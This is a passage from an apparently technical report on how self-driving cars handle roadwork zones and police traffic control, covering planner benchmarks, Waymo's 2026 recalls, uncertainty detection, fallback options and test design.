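Accuracy dropped sharply in new surroundings. In separate open-loop tests of the camera version, the average path error was 0.08 m in simulated towns used for training and 0.61 m in other simulated towns. The F1 score for work-zone edges, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.72 to 0.17. In one new town, Sahu and colleagues raised F1 from 0.08 to 0.36 just by lowering the confidence required to accept an edge from 0.30 to 0.03. The network had drawn many of these edges correctly but given them very low confidence. This is like the low value of p in the coned-lane example, where the software has some evidence of a closure but underestimates the probability of one.

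A closed-loop test can expose mistakes that an average distance doesn't show, because a car that enters a closed lane then has to deal with whatever is in it. No planner drove even 40% of the routes perfectly. WZPlanner's top speed was only 20 mph, so the results are little evidence of how planners would handle freeway closures, where a car has much less time to recover. Besides simulated routes, closed-loop tests can use scenes reconstructed from dashcam videos, such as those Dash2Sim produces.

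### Planning on the German motorway

Xie and colleagues tested small versions of two end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD, without an HD map on their recordings of the German motorway site. They trained each planner on the real recordings, on simulated work zones or on both. The test was open-loop and covered the next two seconds of driving. The table gives the daytime results, averaged over predictions 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds ahead.

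| Training data | UniAD, average error | UniAD, collision rate | VAD, average error | VAD, collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.74 m | 2.14% | 0.62 m | 1.87% |
| Simulated | 7.57 m | 6.98% | 8.32 m | 6.78% |
| Both | 0.66 m | 1.17% | 0.53 m | 1.09% |

Simulated scenes helped only when combined with real recordings, as with object detection. Adding simulated scenes to the recordings reduced collisions by 18% to 45% across both planners, by day and by night, but reduced average error by only 7% to 15%.

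Averaging over time hides the higher collision rates further ahead. When trained on real data, VAD had a daytime collision rate of 0.14% at half a second but 5.13% at two seconds. A planner for motorway speeds needs to look more than two seconds ahead, since a car at 65 mph takes 8.2 seconds to pass the freeway taper described earlier.

Training on simulated scenes alone multiplied the average error by at least ten, but the collision rate by at most about three and a half. A collision is counted only when the path crosses the box around an object, including a cone or barrier, so a path that is 8 m off can end in an empty field without counting as one. A path that passes between two cones into an empty closed lane would also count as safe. If the human driver changed lanes late, that path could have a small average error too, and the planner would score well on both measures while entering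 the closure.

Xie and colleagues also ran both planners in a closed-loop test in CARLA, after training them only on simulated data. The planners' overall driving scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.65 and 0.63 in a single run of 85 routes, 48 of them with work zones. They consider these scores too close to rank the planners. UniAD completed more of each route on average (80% compared with 76%), while VAD committed fewer infractions for the distance it covered. An open-loop test can't show this difference, because the recorded car always completes its route.

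## Obeying people who direct traffic, and knowing when to stop

Lane lines and cones usually stay where they are while a car plans its path, but a flagger (a worker who controls traffic by hand) or a police officer can override them with a gesture. In the United States, traffic law generally gives an officer's directions priority over lights, signs and markings, so a car with a green light should still wait if an officer is holding traffic. This is a brief case of concept shift, since the right response to the same light changes while the officer is directing traffic.

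### Authority, gesture and memory

The car first has to judge whether the person directing traffic has the authority to do so. A uniform, a high-visibility vest, a STOP/SLOW paddle and a position in the road are evidence, but none is conclusive. An instruction can also come from a vehicle, as when a highway patrol car weaves slowly across a freeway to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a robotaxi should do if someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light.

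One answer is to require stronger evidence for an instruction to go than for an instruction to stop. Suppose that wrongly entering a junction is 1,000 times as harmful as wrongly waiting. The car should then go through a red light only if it is at least 99.9% sure that someone's wave is genuine and meant for it, but it should stop for a raised hand even if there is only about a 0.1% chance that the person has authority.

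The ratio is smaller where an unexpected stop is dangerous. Waymo reported a Los Angeles crash to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), in which a driverless car approaching a green light slowed for an officer standing partly in the road. The car began to change lanes, then the light turned yellow and it stopped partly in the next lane. An SUV coming up behind steered left and hit the car's rear corner. The report doesn't describe the officer's gesture, so it doesn't establish whether the car was right to stop.

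The car also has to read the gesture and work out whom it is for. FHWA's manual prescribes standard signals for flaggers. To stop traffic, the flagger shows the STOP side of the paddle and raises the free hand with the palm towards the drivers. To let traffic go, the flagger shows the SLOW side and beckons with the free hand. Police officers' signals vary more, and an officer in the middle of a junction may hold back one stream of traffic with one hand while waving on another with the other. Software that recognises a wave but not the direction the officer is facing could respond to an instruction meant for other drivers.

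Finally, the car has to retain the instruction, which still applies when the person directing traffic is hidden. A traffic light is mounted where drivers can usually see it, but a bus or lorry can easily block the view of a person standing in the road.

### The collision behind recall 26E087

Waymo filed a recall over this problem on 19 November 2026, the same day as its recall over closed freeway lanes. The recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Numbered 26E087, it covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

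*Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report in Tiền Phong that draws on the car site Carscoops, says that a Waymo car recognised an officer's stop signal and stopped. Crossing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction ahead was clear, the car moved off without a signal to go and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. Waymo concluded that its software did not reliably retain an instruction when the person who gave it was hidden from view.

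A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA (2026) probably describes the same collision. At 10:01 a.m. one day in May 2026, a driverless Waymo car was heading west in Austin, Texas, towards a junction where police were directing traffic. It stopped, waited for the cross traffic to clear and entered the junction. An officer then directed a southbound passenger car into the junction from the Waymo's right. The Waymo slowed to yield, but the two cars collided at their front corners while the Waymo was travelling at 8 mph. Tow trucks removed both cars, and Waymo reported no injuries.

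The crash report matches the recall on the month, the police officers and the order of events. It doesn't give the day, and only AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives a date for the recall collision (8 May). The crash report also doesn't mention that the car lost sight of an officer, so that explanation comes only from accounts of the recall. It does list the car as operating within its operational design domain (ODD), so Waymo can't say its cars were never meant to handle a junction under police control.

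AutoSpies writes that Waymo began rolling out a software update in mid-September, and The Straits Times reports that the company finished on 6 November, about six months after the crash. According to Tiền Phong, the crash was the only collision that Waymo linked to the fault. That count leaves out any cars that moved off too early and hit nothing. Including them would give a better measure of how often the software lost an instruction.

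An earlier recall involved similar behaviour. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or folded its stop arm. The cause may have been different, however, because the filing also mentions features Waymo designed to keep its cars from holding up buses.

### How long an instruction lasts

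The Austin car seems to have gone because the junction was empty. That is often reasonable at an ordinary junction, but an officer directing traffic normally empties the junction before releasing the next stream, which may not be the car's. The gap after the cross traffic clears is therefore a particularly bad time for a car to guess that it can go.

A simple model shows how long the car would have to wait before a guess was safe. Suppose that officers hold a stream of traffic for 30 seconds on average and are equally likely to release it at any moment. If the car loses sight of the officer for t seconds, the probability that the stop instruction still applies is

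P(still stopped) = e^(−t/30).

This gives an 85% chance that the instruction still holds after 5 seconds and a 51% chance after 20. To be 99.9% sure that the officer has released it, the car would have to wait about three and a half minutes. Keeping the instruction in memory until the officer comes back into view is much better.

The software also needs a way to end an officer's instruction to stop, or the car could wait indefinitely after the officer has left. A clear gesture to go should end it, as should good evidence that the officer has left and other drivers are obeying the lights again. If neither appears within a minute or so, the car can contact remote staff to look through its cameras instead of entering the junction.

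### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Sometimes nobody tells the car to stop, but the scene is unlike anything its software can handle reliably. Developers can use several signals to detect such scenes.

Model confidence is the easiest measure of uncertainty to obtain. A network that classifies a lane as open or closed gives each answer a probability, and the car can become more cautious when the higher probability is below, say, 90%.

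Measuring disagreement between models requires several networks, trained from different starting points or on different data. Suppose five networks each plan a path past some cones. Three of the paths stay in the current lane, and two move 3.66 m (12 ft) left into the next one. The spread shows that the scene is ambiguous. The car shouldn't simply average the paths, because the result would be 1.46 m to the left and might run through the cones.

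Out-of-distribution detection measures how far an input is from the training data. The software can compare the network's internal description of the current image with those of the training images, and raise an alarm if even the closest ones are far away. If engineers set the limit so that 99% of ordinary scenes pass, the other 1% will still raise an alarm. Unusual but harmless images, such as a lorry painted to look like a fish, may also raise one.

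A conflict between the map and the sensors can reveal a change even when each object looks familiar. However, the best network in Lambert and Hays's main comparison, described earlier, averaged only 72% accuracy on real map changes.

Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) compared several of these approaches in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a benchmark of road scenes with unfamiliar objects such as animals and odd vehicles. The table shows the share of ordinary pixels each method wrongly flagged when set to catch 95% of the pixels on unfamiliar objects.

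| Method | Ordinary pixels wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Low model confidence | 72% |
| Disagreement between several networks | 91% |
| A network trained to be unsure about unfamiliar objects | 15% |

At this setting, the first two methods would be useless for deciding when to brake. Training with examples of unfamiliar objects helped greatly, and newer methods have improved on these results. But the benchmark tests detection of unfamiliar objects, while a work zone can consist entirely of familiar ones, so a detector trained to recognize cones may not flag thirteen of them across a lane.

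### Why a network can be confidently wrong

A classification network gives each possible answer a score z and typically converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

P(answer i) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ)).

The network's probabilities always add up to 100%, so if the only options are "open lane" and "closed lane", it has to divide the full 100% between them even when the camera shows wet concrete.

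With two options, the probability depends only on the difference between their scores. A difference of 2 gives the higher-scoring option a probability of 88%, a difference of 4 gives 98%, and a difference of 8 gives 99.97%. Many networks respond roughly in proportion to certain features of an image, such as its brightness or contrast. An image with far more of such a feature than any training image can therefore produce a very large difference, and so very high confidence.

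A network can also be confident and wrong on an image that looks ordinary. In the earlier example with old lane paint, crossing the line was correct in only one training case in 1,000. A network that had learned only from the paint would be 99.9% confident in staying behind the line. It would be right on ordinary roads, but at the work zone it would be just as confident and always wrong. More networks trained on the same recordings would probably give the same answer.

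Concept shift can thus make confidence, disagreement and out-of-distribution checks all fail at once. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on Waymo's earlier construction-zone recall, lists failure to recognise the zone as one reason cars might drive through it at speed. Nothing prompts such a car to slow down or request help, however good its emergency procedures are.

### Slowing, stopping, reversing and asking for help

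If the car does detect a problem, it still has to choose a response. The table compares the main options.

| Response | Useful when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The car needs time to collect more evidence | The road ahead is impassable, or traffic behind is fast |
| Stop | The way ahead may be blocked, or a person has signalled the car to stop | The car is in a live freeway lane, on rails or in an ambulance's way |
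| Reverse out | The car has just entered the wrong place slowly and the space behind is empty | Traffic, workers or a train may be behind |
| Ask remote staff | The car can wait safely | Seconds matter, or many cars need help at once |

A self-driving car needs to stop before a hazard it can't safely drive through, not just slow down. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. An open trench would also call for a complete stop.

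An automated driving system that can't continue should reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state. How safe that state is depends on where the car stops. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. The road had no shoulder there, so the car stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 m past the entrance ramp.

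Four vehicles entered the freeway and went around the stopped Waymo safely. After two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV trying to pass it collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 ft onto a road below. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain. The Waymo had followed the rule against driving where it wasn't qualified, but driving slowly to the next exit might have been safer.

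Each vehicle that has to avoid the stopped car adds to the danger. On the sample freeway from earlier, 1,200 vehicles an hour across three lanes would mean one every nine seconds in each lane, so about 67 drivers would have to change lanes or brake during a ten-minute stop. At 65 mph they need about 645 ft to stop, and a driver following a lorry may not see the stationary car until the lorry swerves around it.

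Understanding AI also reviewed 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymo cars between August 2025 and March 2026. Its categories add up to at least 41 crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo or a queue containing one. Most of these were ordinary stops, such as at red lights, so they show that a car can be hit while doing nothing wrong, but they don't measure the risk of stopping for lack of a better plan.

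The same review found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always being too cautious. In the freeway incidents later in 2026, however, cars entered closed lanes. Making the software stop more readily would reduce errors like these but increase errors of excessive caution.

A work zone often makes it harder to find a safe place to stop. The crew may have closed the shoulder or turned it into a driving lane. The buffer beyond the taper is a poor place to park because it gives a vehicle that has gone off course room to stop before it reaches the workers, and a parked car takes up some of that room. It would make sense for the software to keep track of the next usable shoulder or exit before it needs one, and to leave the freeway at the first sign of a problem instead of continuing until it has to stop.

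Staying still on rail tracks can be the worst choice, because a train may not be able to stop in time. Reversing, as the cars in Phoenix and San Diego both did, can be right if the way behind is clear. On a freeway, reversing would usually take the car towards approaching traffic or, in a closed lane, towards construction vehicles.

### What remote staff can do

Remote assistance works best for questions that can wait, such as whether an officer has left or which side of a parked digger to pass. It is too slow for a car at freeway speed. A car at 65 mph travels about 1,900 ft in the 20 seconds a staff member might need to connect, study the cameras and answer. The taper and buffer in the earlier example total 1,425 ft, so the car would reach the workers' area before the answer arrived.

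Many cars may also need help at the same time. If a power failure like the one in San Francisco in December 2025 stopped 60 cars at dark traffic lights, and five remote staff each handled one car a minute, the last car would wait 12 minutes. So remote assistance that is adequate on a normal day can leave cars blocking streets during an emergency.

People at the scene may then have to step in. During a deadly shooting in Austin, a Waymo car was in the road as an ambulance tried to get through. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes a video in which the car inches forward without clearing the way. An officer then appears to talk to the company through the car's external speaker, gets in and drives it away. Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the road and the officer had helped. The head of the local ambulance service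 said crews reached the scene within 57 seconds and he didn't believe the delay affected any patient.

The outcome depended on an officer being free to move the car. In a construction zone, a flagger who leaves their post to deal with a stopped robotaxi is no longer controlling the other traffic.

### When the fallback is a human driver

With driver assistance, the fallback is the driver, who has to notice the hazard or receive a warning early enough to act.

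On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 using driver assistance hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, China. Three people died. In a timeline published on 1 April, Xiaomi said a crew had closed the car's side of the road with barriers and diverted traffic to the opposite side.

| Time | What the car recorded |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Driver assistance is on, and the speed is 116 km/h |
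| 22:28:17 | The car gives a mild distraction warning |
| 22:36:48 | The car tells the driver to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and starts to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers left and presses the brake pedal 31% of the way |
| 22:44:26 | The speed is 105 km/h, and the brake pedal is at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier |

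Xiaomi's timeline shows that the car slowed down only in the last few seconds before the impact, although Liao and colleagues write that it failed to decelerate as it approached the site. The last speed Xiaomi could confirm was about 97 km/h, at which the car still had about 70% of the kinetic energy it had at 116 km/h.

The obstacle warning came roughly two to four seconds before the impact. The interval is inexact because the times are in whole seconds. The driver took over about one second after the warning, which is fast. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) found a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 129 studies. Most of those studies used simulators, and takeover time is usually measured up to the driver's first action, which may come before the driver fully understands the scene.

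A car at 116 km/h travels 88 m in 2.72 seconds. Hard braking at 8 m/s² then takes another 65 m. An average driver would therefore need the warning about 153 m before the barrier, or 4.7 seconds at that speed, to stop in time. The SU7's driver reacted more than 1.5 seconds faster than average, but did not brake hard enough at first to stop in the time left. With so little time, a driver also has to decide whether to brake or steer, and may not yet know where the open lane is.

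Drivers took over much less hurriedly in the Federal Highway Administration's runway test, described earlier. Even those who received the later messages took about 8 seconds to switch off the assistance. With that long a delay, the car on the Anhui expressway would have hit the barrier before its driver touched the controls.

The two distraction and steering-wheel warnings don't change this comparison much, because the later one came more than seven and a half minutes before the obstacle warning and was not about roadworks. Xiaomi's timeline doesn't show where the driver was looking in the last seconds, or when the barriers first became visible in the headlights. An attentive driver might have seen them before the obstacle warning.

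Xiaomi said that automatic emergency braking on this version of the car responded to vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers, but not to objects such as cones and water-filled barriers. The driver was therefore the only fallback if the assistance software detected such an object late.

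## Testing before the car meets real work zones

Developers can look for mistakes like these before release, starting with tests based on lists and recordings and ending with tests on public roads. The early tests are inexpensive and cover many cases, while the later ones are slow and cover few cases but are closer to what the car will meet in service.

### Five stages of testing

Engineers first list the situations the car has to handle. For the freeway closure described earlier, with thirteen cones across the right-hand lane, the list includes the same closure at night, in rain or with a sign missing. Engineers can use the list to find situations that have no test yet, but not to learn how the car performs. The list also leaves out any situation its writers haven't recorded or thought of.

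Developers can replay recorded drives through new software. If a recording includes a closure, they can quickly check whether the new version detects the cones earlier, using real sensor data. But a replay is an open-loop test, so it can't show where the car would go if the new software were steering.

In a closed-loop simulation, the car's actions affect what happens next, and engineers can move a cone or add a lorry and rerun the scene. The result depends on how well the simulator imitates sensors, tyres and other drivers. If simulated drivers always brake for a merging car, a late merge will look safe. Xie and colleagues found that simulated scenes were a poor substitute for real ones in training, which is a reason to be cautious about simulated tests too.

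Closed-track tests use the car's real sensors, brakes and steering around real cones. They can expose problems that nobody programmed into the simulator, such as glare from a wet sign. But each layout takes time to set up and staff have to stage the traffic, so the tests cover few layouts and produce few unexpected situations.

Finally, the car drives on public roads with a safety driver. The work crews and traffic are real, but when the safety driver takes over, engineers can only estimate what the car would have done, by simulating the next few seconds. For example, if the driver brakes 300 ft before the cones, the car might have been about to merge.

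Road tests also produce few examples of lane or road closures. If a car passes n independent closures without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A test fleet that meets 20 closures a week would need 15 weeks without a failure to show a rate below 1%, and a major software change in week ten would make much of that evidence out of date.

### Choosing among 144 cases

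Suppose the list covers the six highway layouts described earlier, four conditions of light and weather (day or night, dry or wet), three levels of traffic and two sign states (all visible or one missing). That makes

6 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 144 cases.

The positions of the cones multiply the number of cases. If every layout had thirteen cones and each could be standing or missing, there would be 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements for each original case, or about 1.18 million cases in total. Simulating them at 15 seconds each would take about 205 days of simulated driving, which many computers could share. Running them on a track at half an hour each would take 67 years.

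Engineers can start with 24 of the 144 cases, which are enough to include every pair of conditions at least once, such as a lane shift at night in the rain or heavy traffic with a missing sign. But this set can miss a failure that happens only when three conditions occur together.

To decide where to test more, engineers can estimate

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × severity,

where exposure is how often the car meets the case and severity is the harm if it fails. Nobody knows the failure rate before testing, so exposure times severity is a reasonable first ranking. The figures in the table are invented, and severity is on an arbitrary scale.

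| Case | Exposure per million miles | Severity | Exposure × severity | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lane closed, day, dry, moderate traffic, all signs | 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| One lane closed, night, wet, light traffic, sign missing | 5 | 100 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Half the road closed, night, wet, heavy traffic, sign missing | 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Shoulder work, day, dry, light traffic, all signs | 400 | 1 | 400 | 1,200 |

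The last column uses the 3/n rule to show how many runs it takes to bring the expected harm of each case below 1 per million miles. The third case is 800 times rarer than the fourth but needs more runs, because a mistake could cause a head-on collision. The runs also have to differ from one another, for example in their cones, because repeating an identical simulation adds no evidence.

Engineers should update the ranking as results come in. If the car failed 10 of its first 100 runs in the third case, the expected harm would be 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 50, and that case would need attention before any the car was passing. Engineers should also pick some tests at random from all 144 cases, because an exposure of zero in the company's records may only mean that its cars have not encountered the case yet.

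### Turning dashcam videos into simulations

People usually build simulated work zones by hand, as Sahu and colleagues did for their 76 layouts. *Dash2Sim* describes software that builds them from the ROADWork videos instead. The software turned 4,375 videos into ROADWork4D, a dataset of 4,244 scenes and 35 hours of driving from 17 American cities.

A video from one moving camera doesn't show how large a scene is, because a small street close by and a large one farther away can produce the same images. The software therefore fetches Google Street View photographs taken near the route, whose positions are known, and matches them with the video. This gives the scene its true scale and places the car's path on a map. The software then estimates the distance to each point in the image, tracks the vehicles, cones and other objects, and puts a three-dimensional box around each one. Finally, it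 adds a street map from OpenStreetMap and loads everything into the driving simulator nuPlan.

The researchers checked the car's reconstructed path against nuScenes recordings, which include accurate positions. After aligning the two paths, they found a typical error of about 8 cm and a scale within 0.3% of the true value. Without Street View, the reconstruction failed in more than half the scenes. The path's position on the map was much less accurate, with errors of 3 to 9 m, or up to about two and a half freeway lanes.

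The detected cones are less reliable than the path, and a misplaced cone can make a closed lane look open. On images from the Workzone3D dataset, the model that draws the boxes had an average precision of 0.13 for cones and 0.33 for barrels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding lidar distances barely changed either score. The full system also smooths each object's position over time, so these single-image scores may understate its accuracy.

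To find usable scenes without checking each by hand, the researchers replayed each human driver's path in the simulator. None of the drivers had caused an accident, so a low score suggested an error in the reconstruction or the map. The path scored above 90 out of 100 in 2,201 scenes, about half of the total, and the researchers used these to test planners.

This check probably removes some of the hardest work zones, because nuPlan penalises hard braking and a correct path can seem to leave the road if the map lacks a temporary lane. The check can also miss errors, because a misplaced cone may not affect the score unless it is in the driver's path. The videos all show daytime driving in good weather, so they could supply only one of the four light and weather conditions in the list of 144 cases.

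### How the planners did

The test covered only planning. Each planner received the reconstructed positions of the objects directly, so it couldn't fail by overlooking a cone. The planners had trained on ordinary driving, not ROADWork4D, and drove for 15 seconds in each scene. The main score treated only the lanes along the human driver's route as drivable, while a second version included every mapped lane.

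| Planner | Method | Main score | Collisions | Score with every mapped lane allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 4.3% | 22.9 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 51.8% | 30.9 |
| Pluto, learned part only | Learned | 32.7 | 10.5% | 43.0 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 53.0 | 2.2% | 57.4 |
| Pluto | Learned, with rule-based safety checks | 57.5 | 4.7% | 68.8 |

The planners that use rules did best, but even the full version of Pluto fell far below the human drivers' scores of 90 or more. A low collision rate can be misleading. PlanTF had few collisions because it barely moved along its route, and PDM-Closed can't make the lane changes that many work zones require.

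Pluto left the permitted area in 17.8% of scenes under the main rule, but in only 1.2% when every mapped lane counted. When it broke the main rule, it was usually still on the mapped road but outside the lanes the human had used. *Dash2Sim* attributes this to Pluto's tendency to follow lane centrelines, the same problem as with the shifted lane described earlier. But some of these paths may have been harmless, because the main rule also penalises a car for choosing a different open lane.

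Work-zone layouts, rather than traffic, caused most of the difficulty for the two best planners. When the researchers removed all moving vehicles and people, Pluto's score rose only from 57.5 to 62.2 and PDM-Closed's from 53.0 to 56.4.

The simulated drivers follow simple rules and can't negotiate a merge or obey a flagger, and the scenes have no traffic lights. The researchers say it is still unknown whether scores like these predict performance on the road.

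To test recognition as well, the simulator would have to generate realistic camera images as the car moves. The researchers took a step towards this with 100 of the videos, where their distance estimates reduced a standard measure of visual error for cones by 20%. They haven't yet built a closed-loop test that uses such images.

### Pennsylvania's track and road tests

Pennsylvania's transport department, PennDOT, received about $8.4 million from the federal government to test automated vehicles in work zones, according to PennDOT's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Demonstration Project*. The project set out to compare three aids. The first was connectivity, using radio equipment on traffic control devices, workers and vehicles. The second was special coatings to make lane markings and devices easier for sensors to detect. The third was an HD map of each work zone, which a Penn State mapping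 van would make for Carnegie Mellon's self-driving car.

*Testing Plan for the Safe Integration of Automated Vehicles into Work Zones* (Beers, Rasbach and Petrie, 2022) divides the work into four stages. In the experimentation stage, the team would set up the equipment and initial models. It would then use simulations to adjust the car's behaviour before any physical test. Closed-track tests would come next, followed by limited tests on public roads.

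By early 2024, the team had tested 16 of its 17 planned scenarios in simulation and on a track and was preparing for road tests, according to U.S. DOT (2024). U.S. DOT's *PennDOT Tests Safe the Integration of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* describes two of the track tests. In one, a closure forced the car to move over two lanes. In the other, a temporary signal made traffic from both directions take turns on one stretch of road. The team ran both tests with and without radio messages. It wanted the car to drive as safely as an attentive human.

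Sahu and colleagues (2025) report tests in simulation, on a track and on public roads, covering more than 20 scenarios. They say their videos show that safe driving through many kinds of work zone is feasible. A successful run shows that the car can handle a layout, but it is little evidence of how often the car would fail. By the 3/n rule, even 20 failure-free runs would show only that the failure rate was below about 15%.

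Neither U.S. DOT's account of the track tests nor PennDOT's project page gives a figure for how much any of the aids helped. An earlier version of PennDOT's page lists a final report, where such a comparison would belong.

Three aids that can each be on or off make eight combinations, so testing every combination once in 17 scenarios takes 136 runs. Testing only "all on" against "all off" would take 34 runs but couldn't show which aid made the difference. The aids may also overlap. If the HD map already contains the closure, a radio message with the same information may add nothing.

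The runs without radio messages also matter because many work zones won't have the equipment to send them, and the Iowa data showed that even official reports can be off by miles or hours. A car that does well only with correct information isn't ready for work zones where that information is missing or wrong.

The planned road tests were also easier than ordinary service because the team intended to coordinate with the construction crew beforehand and install its communications equipment at the site. Such tests can show how the car handles real traffic and cones, but not how it handles a work zone without advance information.

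### Holding out whole sites

A fair test needs data that the software didn't train on. Setting aside a random 10% of all images is the easiest method, but it makes the test too easy because consecutive images are nearly identical. If a camera records ten images a second, a car at 65 mph moves only 9.5 ft between them. The chance that both neighbours of a test image are also in the test set is 10% × 10%, or 1%. The other 99% of test images have at least one neighbour in the training data, so the software can score well by memorising the site.

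If engineers instead test the software on sites they kept entirely out of its training data, it has to handle cones, signs and streets it hasn't seen before. This is closer to what a robotaxi faces at its next work zone.

WZPlanner's results, described earlier, show how much accuracy can drop in unfamiliar simulated towns. The camera version's overall F1 score was 0.93 in the two towns that supplied its training data and 0.45 in four others. In an earlier experiment, Sahu and colleagues split the images at random, so the same row of cones could appear in both the training and test images, in different light or weather.

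The researchers also trained the network further on real recordings from three scenarios and tested it on a fourth. It scored 0.84 overall but only 0.51 on work-zone edges. Testing on a single scenario gives a rough estimate, even with thousands of images from one site, because another scenario might be much easier or harder.

Engineers should hold out from the training data whatever will be new when the car goes into service, and use it for testing. To judge whether the car is ready for a new city, they need to hold out whole cities. For a new light rail line, they could hold out every street with a reserved track.

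In *Dash2Sim*, researchers trained PlanTF on scenes from one city, then from more cities, up to all 17, and tested every version on scenes from all 17. The score rose as they added cities, mostly over the first ten, and they concluded that variety across cities helps. But each city they added to the training data was also in the test, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with that city. Keeping five cities out of training throughout would separate the two effects.

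Even a good held-out set becomes less reliable as engineers reuse it. If they compare 50 versions of the software on the same ten sites and release the best, they have partly fitted the software to those sites. They also need a final set that they use only once.

### What the safety standards ask about unknown situations

Sites held out for testing are still places that someone has recorded. Two safety standards also call for developers to consider situations that nobody has listed or recorded.

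ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when the cameras and software work as designed but the design can't handle the situation. The standard sorts situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. For example, a closure with a missing sign might be a known hazard, while a layout that the car can't handle and the developer hasn't anticipated is an unknown one.

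The developer can test each known hazardous situation and show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. It also has to search for unknown ones through long drives, randomised simulations and analysis of the sensors' weaknesses, then argue that the risk from any it hasn't found is acceptable too. When the search reveals a new hazardous situation, engineers can improve the software or exclude the situation from the car's operational design domain (ODD).

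UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It doesn't specify a number of test miles. The developer has to justify its evidence, including how it handles gaps and surprises, and an independent assessor reviews the argument. The developer also has to choose measurements that would reveal a wrong assumption in the argument.

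One such measurement could be how often cars meet a new kind of layout. Statisticians have a simple method for this, the Good–Turing estimate:

P(next layout is new) ≈ layouts seen exactly once / all work zones seen.

If a test fleet has passed 2,000 work zones and seen 30 kinds of layout exactly once each, the chance that the next work zone has a kind of layout it hasn't seen is about 1.5%. At that rate, a fleet that passed 1,000 work zones a day would meet about 15 new layouts daily. Many would be harmless, and the number depends on how finely engineers divide layouts into kinds.

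The estimate also assumes that future work zones come from the same mix as past ones. A new city or a new type of construction project breaks that assumption, so a safety case that was sound at release can become outdated. Both standards therefore expect developers to keep collecting evidence from driving after release.

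## Judging a fix by Waymo's freeway recalls of 2026

Waymo's freeway recalls show how hard it can be to tell from later driving whether a fix worked. The company recalled its robotaxis in June 2026 for driving into freeway construction zones. All the recalled cars had new software by 29 June, but in the autumn Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again, and the company filed another recall in November. Waymo owns the cars and carries out these recalls by sending them new software rather than taking them to a garage. It describes the fault and the remedy in a filing that NHTSA publishes.

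### Thirteen cars in April and May

On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. According to the filing NHTSA published, Waymo's Field Safety Committee then restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes under construction. Unlike the Phoenix cars, which had missed the signs at closed ramps, these cars were already on the freeway and drove between cones into an adjacent closed lane.

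That week, a passenger named Elliot Slade posted that his Waymo had "sped up to highway speeds through construction trucks" with police behind it, SFist (2026) reported. The car eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Slade may have been in one of the seven cars, but Waymo didn't cite a specific incident when it paused freeway rides.

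Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. Recall 26E035 covers 3,871 cars with the company's fifth-generation driving system, the only ones that could then use freeways without a driver. Waymo said the causes were that the software put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards and that it failed to recognise the construction zone. In the path-cost example described earlier, the first cause corresponds to setting the penalty for entering a closed lane too low, and the second to underestimating the probability that the lane is closed.

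Waymo joined the two causes with "and/or", so the filing doesn't show how many of the seven Bay Area cars recognised the closure and entered it anyway. The total of 13 cars is a minimum, because the committee considered "these and other events" when it restricted freeway driving in May.

### What Waymo changed in June

In its filing of 17 June, published by NHTSA, Waymo promised only software improvements and "additional operational protocols". Its amended filing of 2 July lists six changes. The table pairs each change with a measurement that would help show whether it worked.

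| Change | Useful measurement |
|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | Share of closures the car recognises before the first cone |
| Higher priority for construction zones over other hazards | Share of recognised closures the car still enters |
| Lower speed when the car may be in a construction zone | Speed inside the zone |
| Better response to emergency vehicles when the car may be in a construction zone | Share of police instructions the car obeys there |
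| Operational changes to identify planned closures and keep cars out | Share of planned closures the cars avoid |
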